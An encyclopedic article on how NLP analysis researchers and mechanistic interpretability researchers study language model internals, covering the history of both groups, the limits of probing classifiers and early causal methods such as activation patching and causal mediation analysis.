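# Safety researchers' criticisms of academic NLP analysis and conference review

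## Two groups that study language models from the inside

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with text and speech. Its main tool is now the language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict words. Nobody writes the rules the network follows. Training produces a very large collection of numbers that lets it predict words, and two groups of researchers have tried to find out how. The first group is academics within NLP, who began around 2016 and publish mostly at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Their field is called NLP analysis. The second group works on mechanistic interpretability, a younger programme that tries to reverse engineer the computations inside a network. Chris Olah and colleagues began it with image networks. Many of its members are safety researchers, who study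 AI mainly to reduce the risk that advanced systems cause serious harm. From about 2019, some safety researchers criticised NLP analysis and the conferences that published it.

### Activations and weights

A neural network does arithmetic in layers. A language model first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers. The first layer computes new numbers from these, the second layer works on the results of the first, and so on up to the last, which gives a probability for every word that might come next. The numbers in between are the activations. In the simplest kind of layer, a single unit (a "neuron") multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and puts zero in place of a negative sum:

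$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$$

The $x$'s are activations from the layer before, the $w$'s are the weights, and $a$ is the neuron's activation. With weights of 1 and −0.5, inputs of 2 and 3 give an activation of 0.5, and inputs of 3 and 2 give 2. Training sets the weights, and after that only the activations change from sentence to sentence. Most current language models also use attention, a step that lets the computation at one word draw on activations at other words.

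Anyone with a copy of the model can print all of these numbers, but it is hard to say what they stand for. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats the activations of a whole layer as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A property of the input may then correspond to a direction in that space. Because a direction can involve many neurons, examining neurons one at a time can miss the property.

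In a behavioural test, the researcher feeds sentences to the model and marks its answers without looking at its internals. To study the internals, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations. Researchers can also examine the weights directly, or intervene by changing an activation while the network runs and checking whether the output changes.

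### NLP analysis

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a short history of both groups, dates the first focused studies of linguistic structure in neural models to 2016. Most dealt with recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg, for instance, asked that year how well such a network could learn syntax-sensitive dependencies. Interest grew when the Transformer, an attention-based design from machine translation, began to lead the rankings on standard NLP tasks, because people wanted to know why it worked.

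Linzen went on to organise the first BlackboxNLP workshop with Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi, in Brussels on 1 November 2018. Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi (2018), in *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP*, the proceedings, list three keynotes, eight talks and 47 posters, and name psychology, linguistics and neuroscience as inspirations alongside machine learning. More than 600 attendees of the host conference signed up. In a later report on the workshop, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, found four dominant themes:

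- Some researchers altered the input. Anders Søgaard and colleagues took out the punctuation and found that this hurt neural parsers more than it hurt the previous generation of parsers.
- Some tried to decode linguistic information from activations, often with probes.
- Some redesigned the networks so that people could follow them more easily.
- Some tested networks on simplified or formal languages.

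Only part of this work looked at activations at all, so NLP analysis was wider than probing from the start.

The main ACL conference gave the subject its own track in 2020. Chai, Schluter and Tetreault (2020) explain in *ACL2020 Program Co-Chairs Report* that while the field was pushing for better performance, it had become critical to understand how the best models behave. According to ACL 2020's *General Conference Statistics* (2020), the new track accepted 29 of 95 papers, or 30.5%, leaving out papers that the authors withdrew or that the chairs rejected before review. The conference as a whole accepted 25.2% on the same basis, or 22.7% with those papers included. Analysis papers therefore did a little better than average in the track's first year, by about five papers.

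Much of the criticism concerns conference review. Authors submit a finished paper by a fixed deadline, which for ACL 2020 was 9 December 2019, about seven months before the meeting. They leave their names off because authors and reviewers are not supposed to know each other's identities. The organisers check format and anonymity and immediately reject papers that break the rules (29 that year). Every other paper goes to a track, where an algorithm proposes reviewers and senior area chairs correct the proposals. At least three reviewers assess each paper. The authors may write a rebuttal, the reviewers discuss the paper, an area chair summarises the case, and the senior chairs decide whether to accept it. Chai and colleagues counted 10,111 reviews for 3,429 submissions. Authors can revise a rejected paper and submit it to another conference, where the process starts again.

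### From image networks to language models

Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision. Olah had worked at Google Brain and by 2019 led a team at OpenAI called Clarity. In March 2020 the team published *Zoom In* on Distill, an online machine learning journal that Olah had founded. The essay opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles with commentary from experts in neighbouring fields. The contributors set out to work out what each neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, did and how it connected to the others.

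*Zoom In* made three claims, which the paper called speculative. The claims were that networks contain features people can understand, that weights connect these features into circuits (small parts of the network that carry out an identifiable piece of its computation), and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim, but they gave worked examples of circuits. In one example, the weights of a neuron that responds to cars show that it combines signs of wheels in the lower part of its field of view with signs of windows in the upper part. They also set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how certain neurons respond to curves, and the result behaved much like the original neurons.

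Safety researchers were already using the word "mechanistic". CHAI, a research centre for AI safety, announced a post by one of its members in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (June 2018). *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* describes Filan's idea as, roughly, turning a network into pseudocode, an outline of a program that a person can read. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Olah with the full phrase "mechanistic interpretability" and trace its first public use to the Circuits thread. The phrase does not occur in *Zoom In*. The closest wording is in its note on contributions, which says that in 2018 Olah began trying to understand the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights".

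Olah explained the choice of word in two 2024 social media posts, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint. He chose it to separate work on circuits from saliency maps, then the dominant way of interpreting image networks. A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered most to the network's answer. If the network labels a photograph "dog", the map might highlight the dog's head, but it reveals little about what the network computed from that part of the image. By 2018 several papers had cast doubt on these maps, and many of Olah's colleagues at Google Brain distrusted them. One senior colleague remarked that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such skeptics to reconsider interpretability.

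The contrast was therefore with a technique for images, and neither NLP research nor probing had any part in it. That is easy to miss now that people set "mechanistic" work against probing studies of language models. Olah's slides from a 2020 vision conference point the same way. There Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, asked whether one can reverse engineer a neural network, and observed that interpretability research generally does not try to. (A CNN is a convolutional neural network, the usual design for images at the time.)

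In December 2021, several people from the Circuits thread who had moved to the AI company Anthropic started a new series, about Transformers rather than image networks. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, as the attempt to reverse engineer a Transformer's computations, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article in the Circuits thread, had already used this comparison for image networks, with the weights as the compiled instructions. A March 2022 report described "induction heads", parts of the attention step that help a model continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", some heads find an earlier "A" and others pick up what followed it, so the model predicts "B".

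This approach was new for image networks, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that for language models it continued what NLP researchers were already doing, with much the same methods, and differed mainly in who was doing it. The newcomers came from outside NLP and sometimes from outside machine learning. Many had accepted the argument that language models might endanger humanity and that understanding them better would reduce the danger. From 2021, a training program called MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) became one of the main ways to enter the field. Until mid-2023, the newcomers published mostly on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, talked on Discord and Slack, and met at invitation-only workshops. They seldom submitted to conferences or posted preprints, which are papers made public before or without peer review.

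Many NLP researchers did not know that this community existed. Some later accused it of ignoring their earlier work. By Saphra and Wiegreffe's timeline, the first self-described mechanistic interpretability papers at an academic conference appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a general machine learning meeting. BlackboxNLP and the ACL conferences still had trouble attracting the newcomers.

Saphra and Wiegreffe are not neutral observers. Saphra had work in the first BlackboxNLP workshop, and their paper appeared at the seventh. NLP researchers would be inclined to think, as they do, that the newcomers mostly continued an existing field. Their account of the origin of "mechanistic" is better supported, since they quote Olah.

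### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

As the groups came into contact, the word lost its edges. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses:

- **Narrow technical:** research that finds causal mechanisms, the steps inside a network by which an input leads to an output.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations or weights.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever the method.
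- **Broad cultural:** any research on interpretability in AI, above all on language models.

If an NLP laboratory only trains a probe on a model's activations, the study is mechanistic in both broad senses. It does not meet the narrow technical definition, because it contains no causal test, or the narrow cultural one, because its authors belong to the NLP community. If the laboratory adds an intervention that reveals a causal mechanism, the study meets the narrow technical definition but not the narrow cultural one.

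In 2022 Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, wrote a popular guide to the field. He classed activation patching, which replaces an activation from one input with the corresponding activation from another, as mechanistic. He credited the method to a paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues, but classed that paper as not mechanistic. He wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and its taste in research.

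Academics have also taken up the label, partly, in Saphra and Wiegreffe's view, because it attracts students and grant money. By January 2025 the two groups were writing together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has contributors from Google DeepMind and the safety organisation METR, as well as from Harvard, Northeastern and Tel Aviv universities. The paper defines the aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind what networks can do.

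### Three complaints

Safety researchers make three complaints about academic NLP analysis and conference review. The first is that probing studies show that a model's activations correlate with some property of the input, but not that the model uses that property. The second is that conference reviewers reward novelty and scores on benchmarks, the fixed tests researchers use to rank methods, more than understanding. The third is that slow review and short papers are poorly suited to exploratory work.

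A few people made these complaints piecemeal over several years, in posts, interviews and essays that were often about something else. An early source for the second complaint is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a forum post of 1 November 2019 by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger reported Olah's view that machine learning researchers get academic credit mainly for conference papers that set a new state of the art, the best score so far on a benchmark. Hubinger warned that the post was an interpretation of what Olah believed, and Olah thanked Hubinger for it in the comments.

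Distill made part of the third complaint in its introduction to the Circuits thread, where it remarked that a single circuit was an unusually small topic for a machine learning paper and called combining faster publication with review an open problem. Both texts discuss machine learning or scientific publishing in general, and neither mentions NLP research. Only the complaint about probes was aimed at NLP analysis.

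## What a probe measures and why it cannot show use

Safety researchers criticize studies that treat a high probe score as evidence that the network uses the probed property. Such scores have other weaknesses, most of which NLP researchers documented between 2018 and 2021.

### A probing study step by step

Take a network that somebody has trained to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. A researcher wants to know whether it also represents grammar, and gets a second dataset in which people have marked each word's part of speech. The researcher feeds these sentences to the network and records the activations at one layer. Call the input $x$, the activations $h(x)$ and the part of speech $z$. The network's weights stay as they are. The researcher then trains a separate classifier $g$, the probe, to predict $z$ from $h(x)$, and tests it on $N$ words that played no part in its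 training:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\,g(h(x_i)) = z_i\,\right]$$

Each term in the sum is 1 if the probe predicts the word's part of speech correctly and 0 otherwise, so the accuracy is the share of held-out words the probe gets right.

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review from within NLP, Belinkov (2021) stresses that this number depends on the probe, the network, and the dataset each was trained on. Belinkov traces the method to 2015, when Arne Köhn and, separately, Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. Within a year, others were probing the activations of recurrent networks, and Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio had proposed the same for computer vision.

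Belinkov asks whether a probe score of 87.8% is high or low, which nobody can tell without a comparison. In part-of-speech tagging, a table that lists each word's most frequent tag is already hard to beat, because most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) reports that such a table is 89.9% accurate on newspaper text.

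### A property the network stores and ignores

Now shrink the layer to two numbers, $(a, b)$. Let $a$ be 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let $b$ be 1 for the past tense and −1 for the present. "She loved it" gives (1, 1), "She loves it" gives (1, −1) and "She hated it" gives (−1, 1). The rest of the network computes

$$y = 1 \cdot a + 0 \cdot b$$

and answers "positive" when $y$ is above zero.

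A probe for tense that predicts "past" whenever $b$ is above zero is 100% accurate. The researcher then erases $b$ by setting it to 0 for every sentence. The probe's accuracy falls to 50% if the two tenses are equally common, but the network's outputs do not change, because the network already multiplied $b$ by zero.

Real networks could easily end up like this. Training adjusts weights to reduce errors on the task, and a number the network doesn't use causes no errors, so training may leave it in place. The number may also come directly from the input, since the vectors for "loved" and "loves" already differ.

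A probe can score well on tense even when the network stores nothing about tense, if tense happens to correlate with something the network does store. Suppose the layer holds only the sentiment value $a$, half the reviews are positive, 90% of the positive ones are in the past tense, and 90% of the negative ones are in the present. A probe that outputs "past" whenever $a$ is above zero gets the tense right 90% of the time, although it is detecting only sentiment.

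### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task instead of just reading the answer off the activations. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives an example. If the activations reveal that the current word is "walk", the probe can memorise that "walk" is a verb, and it will score well on "walk" even if the network has nothing that corresponds to verbs.

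Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. For every word in the vocabulary they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with roughly the frequencies that the tags have in real text, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Walk" might become an adverb and remain one throughout. They then trained a probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the random tags. Grammar is no help with this "control task". A probe can only recognise each word and remember its tag. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

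$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a recurrent language model that was widely used at the time. Their simplest probe was linear. It computed a weighted sum of the activations for each tag and picked the tag with the largest sum. The other probes had a hidden layer of neurons between the activations and the output, which let them compute more complicated functions.

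| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the largest did almost as well on nonsense tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten neurons lowered accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a point and made the probe far more selective. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and was the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not help. The large probe's selectivity was 4.1 with a dropout rate of 0.4.

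The check also cast doubt on a comparison between layers. Earlier studies had found slightly better part-of-speech accuracy on ELMo's first layer than on its second, and Hewitt and Liang got the same result with a linear probe, 97.2% against 96.6%. But selectivity was lower on the first layer, 26.0 against 31.4. They suggested that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe was relying on word identity there. If so, the higher accuracy does not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

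Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have reached its score by memorising, not that it did. The control task also assumes that the network does not encode the random tags, so any success on them must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions that assumption. It describes a method that uses prompts to draw the property out of a language model. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but a different test in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion.

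Researchers still use such controls, and now design them around whatever the probe might exploit. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the true labels among activations from the same position. All 50 of the paper's main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

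### Networks that have learned nothing

Zhang and Bowman had come across memorisation a year before Hewitt and Liang, while studying which kind of training teaches a recurrent network the most grammar. They compared language modelling, translation and two other tasks. As a baseline, they froze an untrained network with random weights and trained only the probe.

The probe labeled 93.8% of parts of speech correctly using the untrained network. It reached 97.0% with the best trained network, a language model, while the lookup table got 89.9%. So a network that had not been trained on any English achieved more than half of the language model's gain over the table.

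Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network mixes each word with its neighbours in a scrambled but consistent way, so a probe that sees enough examples can learn which mixtures go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to name the neighbouring words, and the probes did better on the untrained network's activations than on any trained network's. They also cut the probe's training data to 1%, which leaves much less to memorise. Accuracy on the untrained network fell to 74.5%, below the lookup table's 81.8% with the same amount of data. Accuracy on the best language model was still 94.8%.

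This is good evidence that training gives a network grammatical information that a probe can pick up from few examples. The difference barely showed in raw accuracy when data was plentiful. Hewitt and Liang saw something similar when they put an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word vectors. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.1% on the untrained layer and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was only 1.6 on the untrained layer, compared with 8.8 on ELMo's.

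The untrained network is an extreme case of a network that does not use the information a probe finds in it. This network performs no task, yet a probe still finds parts of speech in it 93.8% of the time.

### Amount of information and ease of extraction

Even with good controls, it is unclear what it means for activations to "contain" information about $z$. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the phrase literally. They measured the information as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about $z$:

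$$I(z; h(x)) = H(z) - H(z \mid h(x))$$

$H(z)$ is the uncertainty in bits before anyone looks at the activations, and $H(z \mid h(x))$ is what remains afterwards. The network computes $h(x)$ from $x$ and nothing else. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, implies that such a computation can lose information about $z$ but cannot add any:

$$I(z; h(x)) \le I(z; x)$$

Pimentel and colleagues then assumed that no two different inputs produce exactly the same activations. The assumption is mild, because an exact match between two long lists of numbers is almost impossible. Under this assumption, one could in principle recover $x$ from $h(x)$. The inequality then also holds in the other direction, so the two amounts are equal.

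The activations therefore hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, whatever the network has learned. The same is true of a sentence encrypted with a reversible cipher. Nobody could pick out the verbs in the ciphertext at a glance, but a powerful enough probe with enough data would find them. If "contains information" means this, researchers know the answer to a probing study before they run it.

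Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the activations encode grammar or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy because, in terms of information, there is no difference. Any probe's score gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound, so they recommended using the most accurate probe available, however complex. They also criticised the control task. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solver is a lookup table. Probes that are bad at memorising therefore score better on selectivity, although knowing a language involves a lot of memorising.

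Hewitt and Liang interpreted the same errors differently from Pimentel and colleagues. Hewitt and Liang's larger probe tended to mark names like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural. They suspected that the probe itself was combining separate cues for "plural" and "name", and saw this as a reason to prefer selective probes. Pimentel and colleagues thought the errors were a reason to use an even better probe.

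Their experiments compared BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector and ignores context. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. The best probe on a multilingual version of BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits, and the best on fastText reduced it to 0.39. The advantage of seeing the sentence was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. In six of the eleven languages, BERT showed no advantage or did slightly worse. In theory it cannot do worse, because its activations also reveal which word is present, but the theory assumes an ideal probe and these probes fell short of that.

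Hewitt and Liang's control randomises the labels, while the one Pimentel and colleagues proposed degrades the activations. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, found the two approaches equivalent as long as the control is random. Pimentel and colleagues also accepted that many researchers really want to know how easily a property can be extracted, but they urged others to define this rather than trying it themselves. In one attempt from the same year, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, so a complicated probe makes the message longer.

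It is more useful to measure how easily a property can be extracted from the activations than how much information about it they contain. Later layers begin by taking weighted sums of the activations they receive, so they could extract any property that a linear probe can. That makes it reasonable to suspect that the network uses the property, but it doesn't show that it does. In the example with two numbers, tense is as easy to extract as any property could be, yet the network gives it a weight of zero.

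### Tense in a network that had no use for it

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy produced something close to this in working networks. Their task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard dataset of 392,702 training pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it cannot help a network classify them. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample of the full dataset.

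Then they probed both networks for tense, using other sentences on which guessing would be right 50% of the time. No word that could give away the answer appeared in both the probe's training and test data, so memorising words could not help. They repeated the experiment with pairs whose subjects were all singular and with pairs whose objects were all singular. The table shows probe accuracy for one of their recurrent networks.

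| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varies (%) | Pretrained word vectors, property constant (%) | Random word vectors, property varies (%) | Random word vectors, property constant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

In the first two columns, the probe does equally well whether or not learning the property would help the network with its training task. The network trained only on past-tense pairs was also no worse at inference, scoring 65.1% on past-tense test pairs against 63.5% for the comparison network.

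Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the word vectors from random values instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell by almost 20 points, but it stayed above chance and was still nearly the same for both networks.

Some present-tense sentences probably got through the filter, because a program assigned the tenses and its labels matched those of the standard probing benchmark 89.4% of the time. The networks were also small, and none was a Transformer. A second experiment avoided the labelling problem by using artificial data. Its "sentences" were pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and the second string was counted as following from the first if both began with the same letter. The researchers then inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c did not affect the answer,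 but a probe could detect it in the network's activations with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information.

Ravichander and colleagues concluded that probing should not be used to identify the information a model relies on. They added that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. Later layers cannot use a property that is absent from the activations, although a probe may also fail because it is too weak to detect a property that is present. They pointed to methods that intervene on the activations as a way to establish that a model uses a property.

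### Who called probing correlational

Belinkov's review of probing appeared as a preprint in February 2021 and in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 2022. It lists "the correlational nature of the method" among the existing criticisms, devotes a section to correlation and causation, and recommends interventions as better equipped to provide insight into a model. It also notes that researchers must choose the property in advance, a limitation that applies even to a perfect probe. This restricts studies to properties for which labelled data exist, often only in English, and a probe for tense will never reveal that the network tracks something nobody thought of.

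It is much harder to find a safety researcher who makes this complaint explicitly. Even Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, the 2022 guide that described the field as feeling distinct, has only a short, neutral entry on probing. Nanda describes training a linear map to separate inputs with a feature from inputs without it, and says that the resulting direction "likely corresponds to that feature". Nanda does not warn there that the network may ignore the direction, though the entry appears under a heading that classifies probing as a technique from outside mechanistic interpretability.

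The guide's entry on the broader field comes closer to this criticism. Nanda notes that other work on model internals often studies what activations represent, while mechanistic interpretability also studies how the network computes features from earlier ones, by examining weights or intervening. Nanda adds that people in the two areas care about different kinds of evidence. This implies that a probe alone is not enough, but Nanda does not accuse anyone of confusing correlation with causation.

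Elsewhere in the guide, Nanda calls reverse engineering the weights the "gold-standard" of evidence, and ranks causal interventions as a bit less rigorous but easier to apply to real models. Probing uses neither method. Nanda is less strict when describing the properties expected of a feature. One of them is that the feature helps to compute the output, which Nanda defines as mutual information between the feature and the correct output. Like a probing score, this measures correlation. In a dataset where most positive reviews are in the past tense, tense would pass this test even if the network ignored it.

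Nanda set a similar standard in February 2023 on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research. Asked what mechanistic interpretability is, Nanda described wanting to know which algorithms a network runs to get from inputs through intermediate results to outputs. A probe can at most identify one of those intermediate results. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Nanda was "a big convert to probes" and called them simple and boring but effective. "Convert" suggests earlier doubts, though Nanda does not say in that interview that they were about causation.

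On this evidence, the explicit, datable form of the complaint comes from NLP. Ravichander and colleagues published their experiments in May 2020 and Belinkov's review followed nine months later, both before Nanda's guide. Belinkov worked on both, so they are not independent, but they show that the field was publicly criticising its own method. Safety researchers have since adopted some of the remedies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, presents Hewitt and Liang's control tasks as the way to check whether a probe's accuracy is meaningful. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods, extends the label "correlational" to sparse autoencoders, a newer tool popular in mechanistic interpretability.

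## Causal tests in NLP research, 2018 to 2021

In May 2020, Ravichander and colleagues recommended interventions as the way to find out what information a model uses. By then, NLP researchers had been publishing interventions for almost two years.

### Activation patching

In an intervention, a researcher runs the network partway through a sentence's computation, overwrites some activations, and then runs the remaining layers. If the output differs from that of a normal run, the later layers were using something in those activations. Erasing tense in the two-number network described earlier was an intervention, and it left the outputs unchanged.

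The researcher has to choose a new value. Zero is the easiest choice, but the network may never produce a zero at that point in normal use, so the output may change only because the value is unusual. Activation patching reduces this problem by using the value from a run on another sentence.

When a model has to continue "The key to the cabinets", the researcher subtracts its raw score for "are" from its raw score for "is". A positive result means the model is more likely to continue with "is" than with "are".

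1. On the original sentence the result is 3. The researcher saves the activations.
2. The researcher changes "key" to "keys" and runs the model again. The result is −1, so the model now prefers "are".
3. The researcher repeats the run with "keys", but replaces one activation at that word with the saved activation from "key". The result is 2.

Changing the word moved the score by 4 points, from 3 to −1. Patching one activation moved it 3 points back:

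$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{altered}}{\text{original} - \text{altered}} = \frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = \frac{3}{4} = 75\%$$

The patched activation therefore restores 75% of the effect. A different activation might restore 60% on its own, because two parts of a network can carry the same information. The result therefore doesn't show that the rest of the network accounts for the other 25%. Researchers usually patch many places one after another and average over many pairs of sentences to map where the information travels.

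### Correcting a model with a probe

The first BlackboxNLP workshop, in November 2018, included a causal test, though not yet patching. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how a recurrent language model makes a verb agree with its subject. The model has to retain whether the subject was singular or plural, even when nouns that differ in number come between the subject and the verb.

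They began with ordinary probes that predicted the verb's number from the activations at each word. The best probe was right 91% of the time in sentences where the model went on to prefer the correct verb, but only 65% of the time where it preferred the wrong one. The two groups already differed at the subject, before any distracting noun had appeared, which suggested that in the wrong-verb sentences the model was storing the number badly from the start.

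Giulianelli and colleagues then used the probes to adjust the model's activations. They ran the model as far as the subject and calculated a small change to the activations that would bring the probe's prediction closer to the correct number. They then applied the change and ran the model on the rest of the sentence.

On the 41 original test sentences, the share of correct verbs rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. On 369 nonsense versions, made by replacing the original words with random words of the same grammatical type, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. The second gain is more reliable because it amounts to 18 sentences, while the first, though larger in percentage points, amounts to only three.

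The nudge changed the model's choice of verb several words later but hardly affected its other word predictions. If the probe had found a direction that the model does not use, nudging the activations along it should have made no difference. The paper does not report a comparison with random nudges of the same size, which would have made the test stronger.

### Tracing gender bias through a network

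*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought in a more general method from research on cause and effect. In the standard illustration, a drug acts on a disease but also gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which affects the disease too. Causal mediation analysis separates the effect that passes through the aspirin, called a "mediator", from the effect that does not. The paper treated parts of a language model as mediators between the input and the output.

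Their case was gender bias in GPT-2, a Transformer language model from OpenAI. Given "The nurse said that", the model in their example continues with "he" 3.1% of the time and with "she" 22.4% of the time. They measured bias as the ratio of the two:

$$y = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})} = \frac{3.1}{22.4} \approx 0.14$$

Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4% and raises the ratio from 0.14 to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional increase, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

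To measure how much of this passes through one neuron, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave the neuron the value it takes when the word is "man". They called the resulting change in the ratio the indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its "nurse" value. The indirect effect is activation patching, except that it divides the change by the starting ratio instead of the total change. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit this paper and a 2020 paper by Atticus Geiger and colleagues with first applying activation patching to neural networks.

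The smallest standard GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, the units that carry out the attention step. Vig and colleagues tested them on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". Intervening on ten well-chosen heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144, and the first six of these heads were all in layers 4 and 5. In the experiment with professions, intervening on 4% of the neurons matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

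These figures may overstate how concentrated the bias is, because many heads and neurons reduced the effect and a well-chosen subset can leave those out. The evidence that the effect comes from training is much stronger. On the professions data, the total effect was 112.3 in the trained model and 0.12 in a copy with random weights. The probes in Zhang and Bowman's study separated trained from untrained networks much less clearly.

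In a longer version of the paper, Vig and colleagues tested how the effects of individual neurons and attention heads combine. The effects of intervening on each neuron separately added up to 4.0, while intervening on all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. A study that tested only single neurons would therefore have missed nearly all of the effect. For attention heads, the two figures were within about 11% of each other. Results for BERT and similar models were mixed, and in one BERT model, whether the effect was concentrated in a few heads depended on how the researchers scored the possible continuations.

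### Checking a network against an algorithm

Mediation analysis measures how much a component matters, but not what it computes. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used the same kind of swap to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

They explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network first adds $x$ and $y$, stores the sum at some location $L$, and then adds $z$. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the answer is 6. If someone replaced the stored sum with 9, the stored sum for the inputs 4, 5 and 6, this algorithm would output 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should also output 12 when a researcher copies the activation at $L$ from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3).

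A match on one pair of inputs could be luck. If the network and the algorithm agree for every pair and every stored value, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts the network's outputs both in normal runs and after interventions. Geiger and colleagues call the swap an interchange intervention, which they had introduced in their 2020 paper at the third BlackboxNLP workshop.

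The main experiment by Geiger and colleagues used natural language inference, the task on which Ravichander and colleagues had trained their networks. The sentence pairs came from templates. In one example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread." A program labels each pair by comparing matching words, then matching phrases, and so on up to the whole sentence. After training on this task, BERT got 88.5% of the test pairs right, while a recurrent network got 46.3%. Geiger and colleagues wanted to know whether BERT did well because it had learned something like the program's steps.

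For each step, they took 1,000 examples the network had answered correctly and performed the swap on all one million ordered pairs. They then searched for the largest group of examples in which every swap gave the result the algorithm predicted. A swap that should leave the answer unchanged is an easy test to pass, so they counted a group only if it included at least one swap that should change the answer.

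For almost every step, BERT passed the test on a substantial group of examples, while the recurrent network passed on much smaller groups. The algorithm therefore describes BERT well on part of the data. Geiger and colleagues tested each step separately, so the experiment does not show that BERT carries out the whole procedure in order. They also searched only a limited set of locations in the network, because trying all of them would have taken too long.

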